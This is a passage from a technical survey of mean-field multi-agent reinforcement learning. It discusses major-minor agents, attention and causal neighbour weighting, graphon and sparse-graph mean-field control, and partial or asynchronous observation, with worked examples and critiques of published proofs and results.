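Cui, Fabian and colleagues (2024), in *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep such an agent out of the average. The truck is a major agent with its own state $x^0$ and action $u^0$, and the drones are minor agents that share one policy and have distribution $\mu$. The planner observes both $x^0$ and $\mu$, then chooses the truck's action and a decision rule $h$ for the drones. The best value satisfies

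$$V(x^0,\mu)=\max_{h,u^0}\Big\{r(x^0,u^0,\mu)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(x^{0\prime},\mu')\big]\Big\},$$

where the primes mark the next step. Given the truck's state and action, an infinite population of drones moves predictably. The expectation remains because the truck's own next state can be random. If the truck gets stuck in traffic, all the drones have to adjust, so their later distribution is random too.

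The approximation therefore has to average out only the drones. If they have finitely many states, and the rewards, dynamics and policies change at limited rates, the error in predicting the system at any fixed time is of order $1/\sqrt N$. Cui and colleagues deduce that the infinite-population solution becomes optimal among the allowed shared policies as $N$ grows, but they don't say how quickly the lost reward shrinks.

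The learning algorithm, M3FPPO, uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. At each step, one network receives the major agent's state and a histogram of the minor agents. It outputs an action for the major agent and a distribution over actions for each bin of the histogram. Each minor agent draws its own action from the distribution for its bin, and the network is trained on the team's reward. This makes credit assignment easier because the network's output changes the behaviour of all the minor agents at once and has a visible effect on the team's reward.

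Cui and colleagues compared M3FPPO with two standard multi-agent versions of PPO on five tasks. IPPO trains each agent independently, though similar agents share a network, and MAPPO adds a central critic. These are the average returns of the best trained policies with 20 minor agents, where higher is better:

| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | M3FPPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Match a moving pattern (no major agent) | −43.9 | −26.0 | −22.2 |
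| Keep formation around a moving leader | −51.1 | −101.1 | −63.9 |
| Stay near a moving bar but avoid crowds | −350.3 | −342.9 | −303.5 |
| Collect packages for a truck | 735.3 | 803.9 | 1,479.4 |
| Push a large object to a target | −27.1 | −26.7 | −31.3 |

M3FPPO collected 84% more reward than MAPPO in the package task. It did worse than IPPO in the formation task and worse than both IPPO and MAPPO in the pushing task, by more than the reported confidence intervals, although Cui and colleagues write that it matches or outperforms both methods. The comparison may favour M3FPPO, because all three methods used its settings, including large batches of data, which can make IPPO and MAPPO less stable. M3FPPO has less control over individual agents, since all minor agents in the same bin draw from the same action distribution.

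The policy, trained with 300 minor agents, also transferred to other team sizes. In teams of 2 to 50, its performance approached that in a team of 500 as the number of agents grew. Training with as few as five minor agents also worked, although no theorem guarantees a small error at that size.

The dispatcher in Anand and Karmarkar's model is also a major agent, but it sees only a sample of the robots. Anand and Karmarkar give another example with the same structure, in which a central server trains a model with the help of many client devices but can contact only a few of them in each round. Unlike Anand and Karmarkar's robots, the drones in Cui and colleagues' model can slow one another down, because the drones' dynamics may depend on $\mu$.

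Cui and colleagues describe the extension to several major agents as straightforward, but it takes a lot of computation because the planner must track every combination of the major agents' states. Ten trucks with ten possible locations each have $10^{10}$ combinations, not counting the drones.

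## Agents that influence one another unequally

Classes and major agents account for differences between kinds of agent, but influence can also vary between pairs of agents of the same kind. For example, the queue at a road junction depends heavily on the traffic signals at the next junction and hardly at all on those across the city, even if all the signals are identical. An average that weights all other agents equally leaves out these differences in influence.

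### Weights from attention

MF-Q gives each of an agent's $n$ neighbours a weight of $1/n$. The simplest change is to let the weights differ:

$$\check a_i=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}w_{ij}\,a_j,\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1.$$

Suppose a warehouse robot has ten neighbours. One is about to cross its path and goes left, while the other nine are far away and go right. The unweighted share of neighbours going left is 0.1. If the near robot has a weight of 0.55 and each of the others has a weight of 0.05, the weighted share is 0.55.

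MF-Q's derivation also works with a weighted average of the neighbours' actions. If neighbour $j$ contributes $w_{ij}\,q_i(s,a_i,a_j)$ to the Q-function, the sum is exactly linear in that average, just as the unweighted sum is linear in the plain average. This form assumes that neighbours differ only in how strongly they influence the agent. If a robot gains by matching one neighbour and loses by matching another, positive weights cannot express both effects.

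Attention is a common way to learn the weights. A network computes a score $e_{ij}$ for each neighbour from features of the two agents, such as their positions. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(e_{il})}.$$

Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The scoring network is trained with the rest of the system, so nobody has to specify in advance which neighbours matter. The weights can also change from step to step.

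*GAT-MF* (2023) uses graph attention, which computes scores only for agents that share a link in a network. It adds the weighted average to MADDPG, an actor-critic method with centralized critics. In hand-built and real-world scenarios with more than 3,000 agents, it outperformed the best competing method by 42.7%. It also used 19.2% less GPU memory and 86.4% less training time. These figures compare whole algorithms, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the weights.

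### Weights from changes in the agent's own policy

Ma and colleagues object that an attention score measures how similar two agents' features are, which does not necessarily reflect how much one agent influences the other. Nearby agents observe nearly the same things and may get high weights for that reason alone. Attention also requires the other agents' observations, which may not be available.

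Their method, causal mean-field Q-learning (CMFQ), needs only the neighbours' actions. It measures how much the agent's policy would change if one neighbour's action took the place of the whole average. At each step:

1. The agent computes its policy from the plain mean action.
2. For each neighbour $k$, it replaces the mean action with $k$'s action and computes the policy again.
3. It measures the difference between the two policies by their Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_k$, which is zero if they are the same.
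4. It gives neighbour $k$ the weight $w_{ik}=(D_k+\varepsilon)/\sum_l(D_l+\varepsilon)$ and acts on the weighted average.

The constant $\varepsilon$ evens out the weights. If it is very large, they become equal and the method reduces to MF-Q.

For example, suppose three of an agent's neighbours wait and one attacks. Given the plain mean action, the agent advances with probability 0.8 and otherwise retreats. It would advance with probability 0.9 if every neighbour waited and 0.2 if every neighbour attacked. The divergence is 0.04 for each waiting neighbour and 0.83 for the attacker. With $\varepsilon$ near zero, the attacker's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.86.

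By this definition, a neighbour's weight depends only on its action. Two neighbours that both attack get the same weight, even if one is adjacent and the other far away. The new share of action $d$ is

$$\check a_d=\frac{\bar a_d\,(D_d+\varepsilon)}{\sum_{d'}\bar a_{d'}(D_{d'}+\varepsilon)},$$

where $D_d$ is the divergence for that action. The agent can compute this from the state and the plain mean action, so CMFQ gives its network no information that MF-Q lacks. Any advantage must come from presenting the same information in a form that is easier to learn from. The weights also describe the agent's current policy and not the rewards, so they can mislead while that policy is still poor.

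In Ma and colleagues' battles, only CMFQ and a version of MF-Q with attention weights beat MF-Q, and CMFQ also beat the attention version. A version with random weights did worse than MF-Q, so unequal weights don't help by themselves. CMFQ beat the other methods at every tested value of $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 1.

Ma and colleagues then tested CMFQ, trained with 64 agents a side, in larger battles against versions of MF-Q trained at the larger size. CMFQ won nearly every battle with 100 agents a side but only 32% with 400, so retraining still helps if the team grows enough. In the chase, CMFQ's predators learned to drive prey to the edges of the map and to use teammates that had already caught prey as walls. Their total reward was higher than that of predators trained with MF-Q or attention weights, and it changed less as the number of agents grew.

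### Combining near and far

Weighting only nearby agents leaves out the rest of the team. *Multi-scale mean field learning for adaptive decision making in multi-agent systems* (2025) proposes MSMF-Q, which uses two averages. The far field is the plain average of all agents' action probabilities. The near field is an attention-weighted average over an agent's $k$ nearest neighbours, where the attention score is the scaled inner product of a vector computed for the agent and one computed for the neighbour. MSMF-Q adds the two fields and passes the sum to the Q-network.

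The experiments compared MSMF-Q with MF-Q, GMF-Q (which chooses actions by a Boltzmann rule) and AMF-Q (which has attention weights but no far field). In battles with 128 agents a side, MSMF-Q won 88% of its games against MF-Q, 82% against GMF-Q and 58% against AMF-Q. AMF-Q won 82% against MF-Q, so most of the improvement came from attention. Each pairing played 50 rounds, so MSMF-Q beat AMF-Q in 29 of them, and a team would win at least that many against an equal opponent about 16% of the time by chance.

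Average rewards differed less, at 317 for MSMF-Q, 312 for AMF-Q and 302 for MF-Q. The number of neighbours, $k$, had a larger effect. On a similar measure, MSMF-Q's reward rose from 273 with ten neighbours to 340 with 22, then fell slightly with 24. Training time per episode rose by 45% between 10 and 22 neighbours, and the experiments used 16 as a compromise.

In a second task, 256, 512 or 1,024 agents had to leave a railway station, modelled as a grid of 120 by 80 cells. With MF-Q, the agents tended to crowd around a single exit, and the share that escaped fell quickly as the number of agents grew. With MSMF-Q, they spread more evenly over the exits and more of them escaped. This task is better evidence that the far field helps, because an agent that sees only its neighbours can't tell that an exit elsewhere is free.

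The accompanying proof incorrectly bounds the error of the combined average by the sum of the errors of the two separate averages. If the Q-function is linear and each average alone gives the correct value of 1, their sum gives 2.

### When the population average is enough

Learned weights help an agent respond to its neighbours, but a planner for a large population still needs a manageable description of the whole team. In one case, the planner can ignore the network of influence entirely. Mondal and two of the colleagues who worked on agent classes identified this case: Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, describe influence by a matrix $W$, where $W(i,j)$ is the weight of agent $j$ in the average that agent $i$ responds to. Agent $i$'s local state distribution is

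$$\mu^i(x)=\sum_j W(i,j)\,\mathbf 1[x_j=x],$$

where $\mathbf 1[x_j=x]$ is 1 if agent $j$ is in state $x$ and 0 otherwise. The local action distribution $\nu^i$ has the same form.

Each row of $W$ sums to 1, which makes $\mu^i$ a distribution. Each column must also sum to 1, so that every agent has the same total influence, though it may spread that influence unevenly over the others. A matrix with both properties is doubly stochastic. For example, a ring of junctions has such a matrix if each junction gives a weight of one half to each of its two neighbors.

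The reward must be affine in the local averages, meaning linear plus a term that doesn't depend on them:

$$r_i=c^\top\mu^i+d^\top\nu^i+f(x_i,a_i).$$

The vectors $c$ and $d$ are the same for all agents. Write $c(x)$ for the entry of $c$ that belongs to state $x$, and $\mu^N$ for the team's actual state distribution. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\frac1N\sum_i c^\top\mu^i&=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_j W(i,j)\,c(x_j)=\frac1N\sum_j c(x_j)\sum_i W(i,j)\\&=\frac1N\sum_j c(x_j)=c^\top\mu^N.\end{aligned}$$

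The second line holds because each column sums to 1. The same argument applies to actions. For any given states and actions, the team's average reward therefore equals what it would be if every agent responded to the whole population. At a given state distribution, the only remaining error in the reward comes from the randomness of the agents' actions and is of order $\sqrt{A/N}$, where $A$ is the number of actions.

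The condition on columns excludes agents with unusually large influence. Suppose 1,000 agents all respond only to agent 1, which is in state 1 while the others are in state 0. If each agent's reward is the share of the agents it responds to that are in state 1, every agent receives 1, but using the population average instead gives a reward of 0.001.

### Two clusters

The argument fails if the reward is curved. Split $N$ agents into two equal clusters, and let each agent respond equally to all the members of its own cluster and to nobody in the other. This matrix is doubly stochastic. All the agents in one cluster are in state 1, and all those in the other are in state 0. Each agent's reward is

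$$r_i=-\big(p_i-\tfrac12\big)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the local share in state 1. The reward might describe two districts that each need half their ambulances on call and half in reserve. Across the population the share is exactly one half, so ordinary mean-field control predicts a loss of 0. But the local shares are 1 and 0, so every agent loses 1/4, whether there are ten agents or ten million.

For this reward, the missing part has a simple form. If $p$ is the share in the whole population, then

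$$\frac1N\sum_i\big(p_i-\tfrac12\big)^2=\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(p_i).$$

The population average gives the first term but omits the variance between neighbourhoods. A planner that relies on this average treats the city as perfectly balanced and so calculates no benefit from moving ambulances.

A reward that is linear in the local average can also fail the affine condition if its slope depends on the agent's own state. In the Ising model, an agent's reward is proportional to its own spin multiplied by the average spin of its neighbours. If one cluster points up and the other down, every agent has the same spin as all its neighbours and earns the maximum reward, but the population's average spin is zero, so the predicted reward is zero.

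Local averages cause the same problem when they affect how agents change state. Mondal and colleagues allow transition probabilities and policies to depend on the local average, requiring only that they change with it at a limited rate. Their theorem then bounds the total error by a constant times $(\sqrt S+\sqrt A)/\sqrt N$, where $S$ is the number of states. However, the proof replaces the local average with the population average when tracking the state distribution over time.

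The two clusters show that the theorem is false as stated. Let each agent's probability of being in state 1 at the next step be the square of the local share in state 1. Both clusters then stay as they are, so half the population remains in state 1, but ordinary mean-field control predicts that the share falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and then to 1/16. If the reward is the local share in state 1 and $\gamma=0.1$, which satisfies the theorem's conditions, the true discounted value is 0.556 and the predicted value is 0.526 for every $N$. The theorem holds if local averages affect only the rewards, and the agents' transitions and policies depend on their own states and actions.

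The simulations in the same paper go beyond this safe case. Each firm in a network makes a product with a quality from 1 to 10 and decides whether to invest in improving it. Its reward is its own quality minus half the average quality of five neighbouring firms, minus a further 0.5 if it invests. Investing improves quality less when the neighbours' quality is high, so the local average also affects the dynamics. Over 25 random seeds, the gap between the actual and predicted values still shrank as the number of firms grew. The same happened when Mondal and colleagues raised the local average to the power 1.1 or 1.2 in the reward. With these powers, the reward is still nearly linear in the local average, so the test provides little evidence about rewards as curved as the one in the cluster example.

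### Dense networks and graphons

Treating each cluster as a class would fix the two-cluster example, but in many networks influence changes gradually from one agent to the next. *Graphon Mean-Field Control for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes such a network by a graphon, a symmetric function $W(\alpha,\beta)$ of two labels between 0 and 1. Agent $i$ has the label $i/N$, and $W$ gives either the strength of the link between two agents or the probability that they are linked. A constant $W$ treats all pairs alike. For the two clusters, $W$ is 1 if both labels lie on the same side of one half, and 0 otherwise. In other graphons, the labels lie on a circle and links weaken with distance.

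In an infinite population, an agent with label $\alpha$ responds to

$$\mu_t^{\alpha,W}=\int_0^1 W(\alpha,\beta)\,\mu_t^{\beta}\,d\beta,$$

where $\mu_t^\beta$ is the state distribution at label $\beta$. The total need not be 1, because it also records how well connected the agent is. For an agent in the cluster where everyone is in state 1, the integral gives 1/2 for state 1 and 0 for state 0. All its neighbours are therefore in state 1, and the model predicts the correct loss of 1/4.

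Each label has its own policy, so agents in different parts of the network can behave differently. Treating the label as a fixed part of an agent's state reduces the problem to ordinary mean-field control, as in Mekkaoui and Pham's model.

Hu and colleagues prove that the best value for $N$ agents approaches the best value in the graphon model if the networks converge to the graphon in the cut norm. This norm measures the largest difference, over all pairs of groups of agents, between the total strength of the links between the two groups and what the graphon predicts, as a fraction of all possible links. If the networks converge at the rate $1/\sqrt N$, so do the values. The assumptions include limits on how fast rewards and transitions change with the neighbourhood. Policies must also change gradually with the label, so the result doesn't cover plans that give permanently different jobs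 to agents with almost the same label.

A planner can't store a separate distribution for every label between 0 and 1, so Hu and colleagues divide the labels into $M$ blocks, and every agent follows the policy of the nearest block. With five states, three actions and ten blocks, 40 numbers describe the population and 100 describe the policies. They train these policies with PPO. They also prove that the best block policies are nearly optimal for the real team if $M$ and $N$ are large enough and $\gamma(1+L_P)<1$, where $L_P$ is the Lipschitz constant for the transitions. The second condition is similar to those for exchangeable agents. In their experiments, the reward of the finite team came closer to that of the block model as the team grew, and the method performed about as well as established multi-agent algorithms. Mondal and colleagues cite the extra dimensions that blocks add as a reason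 to use the plain population average when the reward is affine.

### When each agent has only a few neighbours

The graphon model works because each agent has so many neighbours that their average state becomes predictable. Suppose every pair of agents has a link with probability 0.1, and each agent is in state 1 with probability one half. In a population of 1,000, an agent has about 100 neighbours, and the share of them in state 1 has a standard deviation of 0.05. In a population of 100,000, an agent has about 10,000 neighbours, and the standard deviation falls to 0.005.

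Many networks don't become denser in this way. A junction usually has about four adjacent junctions, however large the city is. With four neighbours, the share in state 1 has a standard deviation of 0.25 in a network of any size. With the reward $-(p_i-\tfrac12)^2$, the expected loss is 1/16, while a model that replaces the local share with its expected value predicts 0. The probability of a link between two randomly chosen junctions is about $4/N$, so the limiting graphon is zero everywhere and agents have no neighbours in the limiting model.

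Neighbours' states also remain correlated, however large the network. An infected agent, for instance, is more likely than average to have infected neighbours. The correlation persists because each neighbour accounts for a large share of what an agent responds to, a quarter if the agent has four neighbours.

$L^p$ graphons and graphexes extend graphons to moderately sparse networks, but both still require the average number of neighbours to grow without limit as the network grows. This rules out road networks and many social and technical networks in which most agents have few links and a small number have very many.

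### Grouping agents by their number of neighbours

*Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (Fabian, Cui and Koeppl, 2025) replaces the assumption that the network is dense with local weak convergence. This requires that, as the network grows, the probability of finding any particular local pattern around a randomly chosen agent converges. The average number of neighbours can stay finite, even if the variance is infinite.

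In a power-law network where the share $p_k$ of agents with $k$ neighbours is proportional to $k^{-2.5}$, for example, agents have about 1.9 neighbours on average. About 96% of agents have at most five neighbours, but the remaining 4% account for about a third of all link ends, so a model cannot leave them out.

Fabian and colleagues give all agents with $k$ neighbours the same policy $\pi^k$ and describe the states of those agents by a distribution $\mu^k$. The reward is a continuous function of these distributions. They prove that, for any fixed set of policies, the distributions and the total reward of a finite network converge to those of the infinite one. If one of finitely many sets of policies is strictly best in the infinite network, it is also best in every sufficiently large finite network. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to work out how large the network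 must be.

The exact limit is impractical to compute because an agent's state after $t$ steps can depend on every agent within $t$ links, and the number of possible arrangements grows at least exponentially with the number of neighbours. Fabian and colleagues therefore use a "two systems approximation". They choose a threshold $k^*$, track agents with $k \le k^*$ neighbours separately for each $k$, and pool all agents with more than $k^*$ neighbours into one group.

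A randomly chosen neighbour tends to have more links than a randomly chosen agent, because an agent with ten links appears in ten neighbourhoods. In the power-law example, 75% of agents have only one neighbour, but only 38% of neighbours do. The approximate distribution of a neighbour's state takes this into account:

$$\hat G_t=\frac{\sum_k k\,p_k\,\mu_t^k}{\sum_k k\,p_k},$$

where all agents above the threshold share one distribution. An agent above the threshold responds to $\hat G_t$ directly, as in ordinary mean-field control. For an agent with $k\le k^*$ neighbours, the model draws $k$ states independently from $\hat G_t$ and averages the outcome over all possible draws.

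This approach keeps the randomness of small neighbourhoods. Suppose half of all neighbours are infected, and an agent's probability of catching the disease is the square of the infected share of its own neighbours. The expected probability is 0.25 for an agent with very many neighbours, 0.31 for one with four and 0.5 for one with a single neighbour. A model that uses only the average gives 0.25 for all of them.

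The approximation ignores the correlation between neighbours because it draws new neighbours at each step regardless of the agent's state. A more detailed version tracks how an agent's state and its neighbourhood change together, but takes far more computation.

Fabian and colleagues tested the predictions on eight real networks with between 14,000 and 3.2 million agents. The tasks were two epidemics in which agents decide whether to protect themselves (one with and one without lasting immunity), a colouring task and the spread of a rumour. In the colouring task, the agents have to match a target mix of colours while avoiding certain combinations between neighbours. These are the average errors on a network of YouTube users, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and simulated state distributions:

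| Task | $L^p$ graphon | Graphex | Two systems | Detailed version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Epidemic without immunity | 22.9% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Epidemic with immunity | 8.9% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Colouring | 38.5% | 8.8% | 0.2% | too slow |
| Rumour | 19.2% | 4.8% | 3.3% | too slow |

The two systems approximation was more accurate than both older models on every network and task. The margin over graphexes was sometimes small. In the epidemic with immunity on a network of Enron emails, for example, the error was 0.91% for the two systems approximation and 0.99% for graphexes.

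Fabian and colleagues train a planner with PPO to find good policies. The planner observes the state distribution among agents with each number of neighbours and outputs a policy for each group. In the experiments, these policies use only an agent's own state. The LWMFC algorithm trains the planner on the approximate equations. The LWMFMARL algorithm needs no model of the dynamics, because the agents act on the actual network and the planner learns from the resulting distributions and rewards.

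They compared both with IPPO, the independent version of PPO, on artificial power-law networks. Each method trained for 24 hours on 96 processors. The best results with 1,598 agents were as follows, where higher is better:

| Task | IPPO | LWMFMARL | LWMFC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Epidemic without immunity | −22.42 | −11.13 | −13.51 |
| Epidemic with immunity | −7.73 | −6.32 | −7.42 |
| Colouring | −8.15 | −6.94 | −6.97 |
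| Rumour | 0.12 | 0.17 | 1.33 |

The LWMFC figures come from the approximate model rather than the network, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. LWMFMARL ran on the same network as IPPO and did better on every task, as it also did on the three smaller networks. On the rumour task, though, it learned a good policy on only one of the four networks. It scored 1.35 with 860 agents but no more than 0.27 on the others, where IPPO scored almost as much.

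### Neighbourhoods as the planner's state

Grouping agents by their number of neighbours still leaves out who those neighbours are and what surrounds them. Schmidt and Cui (2026), in *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, include this information by defining the planner's state as a probability distribution over neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood records the links around an agent and the states of all agents in that part of the network. In an infinite population, this distribution evolves deterministically under a given policy, so the problem again becomes a single-agent one. If every agent responds to the whole population, or only to itself, the distribution over neighbourhoods reduces to the ordinary distribution over states.

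Schmidt and Cui limit the size of the patterns by considering tasks that end after $T$ steps. An agent's next state depends on its own action and its immediate neighbourhood, so influence travels one link per step. They prove that with $T-t$ steps left, the planner's best value depends only on patterns that reach $T-t$ links from an agent. The planner can then work backwards from the end, as in ordinary dynamic programming, using larger patterns at earlier times.

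The patterns soon become too numerous to list. Suppose each agent has two possible states and four neighbours, and the network has no short loops. If patterns that differ only in the order of the neighbours count as the same, there are 10 patterns that reach one link, 660 that reach two and about 283 million that reach three. The planner needs a distribution over all of them. Schmidt and Cui therefore use graph neural networks, which pass information along one link per layer and don't depend on the order of the neighbours. A three-layer neural network can respond to patterns that reach three links without a separate entry for each one.

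Their convergence theorem applies to shared policies and assumes that the networks converge locally, that the set of allowed policies is compact and that the expected total reward varies continuously with the policy, uniformly over network sizes. As $N$ grows, the best value for $N$ agents then approaches the best value in the limit, and the limiting policy becomes nearly optimal. Like Fabian and colleagues' result, the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Schmidt and Cui describe the earlier method as heuristic but successful, and present their own as the rigorous basis for it.

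The result about distance holds if each agent's policy uses only the states of the agent and its immediate neighbours, as in the basic version of their model. They also conclude that an agent's optimal policy needs no information from more than $T-t$ links away, but this can fail if policies may use states beyond the immediate neighbours. Suppose agents on a very long ring start in random states, 0 or 1. Each agent chooses its next state and then earns a reward equal to the fraction of its two neighbours in the opposite state. Two steps remain when the agents choose, so by this conclusion a view of two links in each direction should be enough. But if six agents in a row start in the same state, the middle two have identical views. Because they follow the same policy, they choose different states with probability at most one half. This affects about 3% of adjacent pairs. With a longer view,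 most of these pairs could use differences further along the ring to choose opposite states.

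## Partial, missing and corrupted information about other agents

MF-Q gives each agent the true mean action of its neighbours, and most policies in mean-field control depend on the true population distribution. In practice, an agent may see only the agents nearby, some agents may be inactive, and sensor readings or messages may be wrong. The damage depends on whether these errors average out and how sensitive the agents' decisions are to them.

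### Estimating the mean action from visible agents

A warehouse robot that sees only seven of its 49 teammates doesn't know the mean action of the whole team. In *Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), each agent keeps a probability distribution over that mean rather than treating the average of the teammates it sees as exact. In the basic version of the method, POMFQ, an agent sees all agents within a fixed radius and none beyond it.

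POMFQ uses a Dirichlet distribution, which gives probabilities for lists of shares that add up to 1. It has one parameter $\eta_d$ for each action $d$. When the agent sees $c_d$ others take action $d$, the parameter becomes $\eta_d+c_d$, and the expected share is

$$\frac{\eta_d+c_d}{\sum_{d'}(\eta_{d'}+c_{d'})}.$$

Suppose all three parameters start at 1 and a robot sees four others go left, two go right and none wait. The visible shares are 0.67, 0.33 and 0, while the expected shares are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, which allows for some hidden teammates waiting. The robot then draws several lists of shares from the distribution and uses their average as the mean action in MF-Q's update. The share going left has a standard deviation of 0.16 in a single draw and 0.016 in the average of 100 draws. Subramanian and colleagues want to keep some of this noise because it makes agents explore and may help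 them escape poor solutions.

The Dirichlet distribution accounts for the uncertainty that comes from seeing few agents, but not for the possibility that those agents are unrepresentative. Anand and colleagues' dispatcher samples its robots at random, whereas here each agent sees only those nearest to it. If robots in another aisle behave differently and affect the outcome, the estimate stays wrong however many nearby robots the agent sees.

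The published pseudocode also initialises the distribution once and then updates it at every step. If the counts accumulate, a robot that has seen seven others for 100 steps has 700 observations. If all seven then suddenly change, the next update moves its estimate by only about one percentage point. Accumulating counts suits the paper's assumption of stationary policies, but agents that are still learning change their policies.

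In another version, the probability of seeing an agent falls exponentially with its distance $d$, as $e^{-d}$, so visible agents are closer than average. If distances in the whole team follow an exponential distribution with mean 5, the visible agents have a mean distance of 0.83. POMFQ corrects for this when it estimates the distribution of distances, and passes the estimate to the Q-function as an extra input. An agent can then tell whether an empty view is likely to mean that no other agents are there.

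Subramanian and colleagues analyse the fixed-radius version. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, gives an error in each share of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of independent observations. (The paper prints the probability as $\delta$.) For seven observations and 95% probability, the limit is 0.51, which says almost nothing about a share between 0 and 1. The paper also uses $n$ for the number of draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but extra draws bring no information about hidden agents. In the example, the average of a million draws is still 0.56, whatever the hidden robots do.

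The rest of the proof has two other problems. Its bound on the error in the Q-function omits a square root, so it shrinks as $1/n$ when it should shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. The final theorem places the learned Q-values within $2(Z+\sqrt2K)$ of those of a Nash equilibrium, where $Z$ is the error from the estimated mean action and $\sqrt2K$ is the most the Q-value can change when the agent switches its own action. The permitted error is at least twice the largest difference between two actions, so the theorem does not guarantee that an agent prefers the better one. The $\sqrt2K$ term is unnecessary, because if two Q-functions differ by at most $Z$ for every action, so do their maxima. Even without it, the theorem would need MF-Q's demanding stage-game condition, and the comparison assumes that agents have the full state.

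The experiments give POMFQ better support. In battles between two teams of 25, each agent saw six to eight of the 50 agents on average. POMFQ won more than half of its 1,000 games against each of MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning. When visibility depended on distance, the version that estimated distances beat the one that didn't. MF-Q sometimes lost to independent Q-learning, so a poor estimate of the mean action can be worse than no estimate. With 20 predators and 40 prey, POMFQ again won the most games, but its lead in training rewards was not statistically significant. All the methods had the same limited view, so POMFQ's advantage must come from how it processes its observations, which includes adding noise.

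*Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) argues that Dirichlet sampling leads to locally optimal solutions and uses graph attention to identify the most important visible neighbours. Graph attention helps when a few visible agents matter most, but its weights can't reveal what hidden agents are doing.

### Observing or computing the population distribution

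In the infinite model without common noise, agents can compute each $\mu_t$ in advance instead of observing it. *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* (2023) extends this to teams whose agents only partially observe their own states.

The calculation requires a model of the dynamics, which agents usually have to learn. Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control*, compare agents that observe the true distribution with agents that compute it from a learned model. Both groups choose their policy with that model. Let $\lambda$ be the largest error in the model's costs and transition probabilities. For an infinite population, the extra discounted cost compared with the best policy is at most

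$$\frac{2\lambda D}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ if agents compute }\mu_t,\qquad \frac{2\lambda D}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \text{ if they observe it},\qquad D=1+\frac{\gamma C}{1-\gamma K}.$$

$C$ is the maximum cost plus a limit on how fast costs change with the distribution. $K$ limits how much a change in the current distribution can alter the next one, and $\gamma K$ must be below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, $C=1.5$, $K=0.8$ and a model error of 0.01, the bound is 1.2 for agents that compute the distribution and 11.6 for agents that observe it. If costs lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound of 11.6 is uninformative.

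These are only upper bounds, and it would be odd if observing the true distribution made a team ten times worse off. The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because the proof for observed distributions does not assume that values in the learned model change smoothly with $\mu$. It uses the true model's values instead, which introduces additional errors. If the learned model satisfies the same smoothness bounds as the true one, a shorter version of the proof gives both groups the same bound.

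Observation can be much better. Suppose a warehouse needs half its robots in the left aisle. At each step, 10% of the robots there drift to the right, but the learned model's estimate is 8%. The planner sends robots back from the right with the probability that would restore an even split if the model were correct.

- Agents that compute the distribution always believe that the split is even, so each robot on the right returns with probability 0.08. The true share on the left follows $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+0.08(1-x_t)$ and settles at 44.4%.
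- Agents that observe the distribution correct for past losses. The share follows $x_{t+1}=0.5-0.02x_t$ and settles at 49.0%.

The model is equally wrong in both cases, but without observation its errors accumulate.

With $N$ agents, each bound gains the same extra term of order $1/\sqrt N$. The benchmark is stronger than Gu and colleagues' because it lets fully informed agents follow different policies. Bayraktar and Kara's taxi fleet simulation compares learned models with the true model, so it does not test whether observing the distribution helps.

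A computed distribution is also wrong if agents disagree about which policy the team is following. In one of Bayraktar and Kara's examples, agents choose between states 0 and 1, and there is no cost if they split evenly or if all choose 0. If half the agents follow the even-split plan and the rest follow the all-0 plan, three quarters end up in state 0. The cost is then 1/4 at every later step, or 2.25 in total at $\gamma=0.9$. (The paper's formula for the total, $\gamma/(1-4\gamma)$, should be $\gamma/(4(1-\gamma))$.) The agents can avoid this by agreeing on a plan at the start.

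If thousands of agents explore independently while learning the model, their random choices cancel out. The population's distribution then follows nearly the same path each time, and the agents learn little about other distributions. Bayraktar and Kara therefore use a shared random signal to select the exploration policy for all agents at once. In the taxi simulation, the fleet visited a much wider range of distributions with the signal than without it.

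When common noise makes the population distribution unpredictable, agents must infer it from their observations. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) formalises this problem for self-interested agents. Two agents in the same state may act differently because their past observations differ, so an exact calculation has to track a distribution over individual histories. With two states, two observations and two actions, there are 131,072 possible histories after five steps.

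### When some agents do not act

In a delivery fleet, some vehicles choose a destination while others are still driving, and those still driving have no current action to include in a mean action. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* argues that substituting each agent's last action introduces a bias that does not vanish as $N$ grows, and breaks the link between the mean action and the current policy.

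Counting "no new action" as an action would make the average well defined again, but would leave out information. For example, when no vehicle is choosing a destination, the mean action is the same whether all the vehicles are on one road or spread over ten. MF-Q could use the full state to distinguish these cases, but that state grows with the number of agents.

The proposed replacement is the population distribution $\mu_t$, because every vehicle has a location or status even when it isn't choosing. If $B_t$ of the $N$ agents act at time $t$, the predicted distribution is

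$$\mu_{t+1}(x')=\sum_x\mu_t(x)\Big[\frac{B_t}{N}\sum_a\pi(a\mid x,\mu_t)P(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t)+\Big(1-\frac{B_t}{N}\Big)P_0(x'\mid x,\mu_t)\Big],$$

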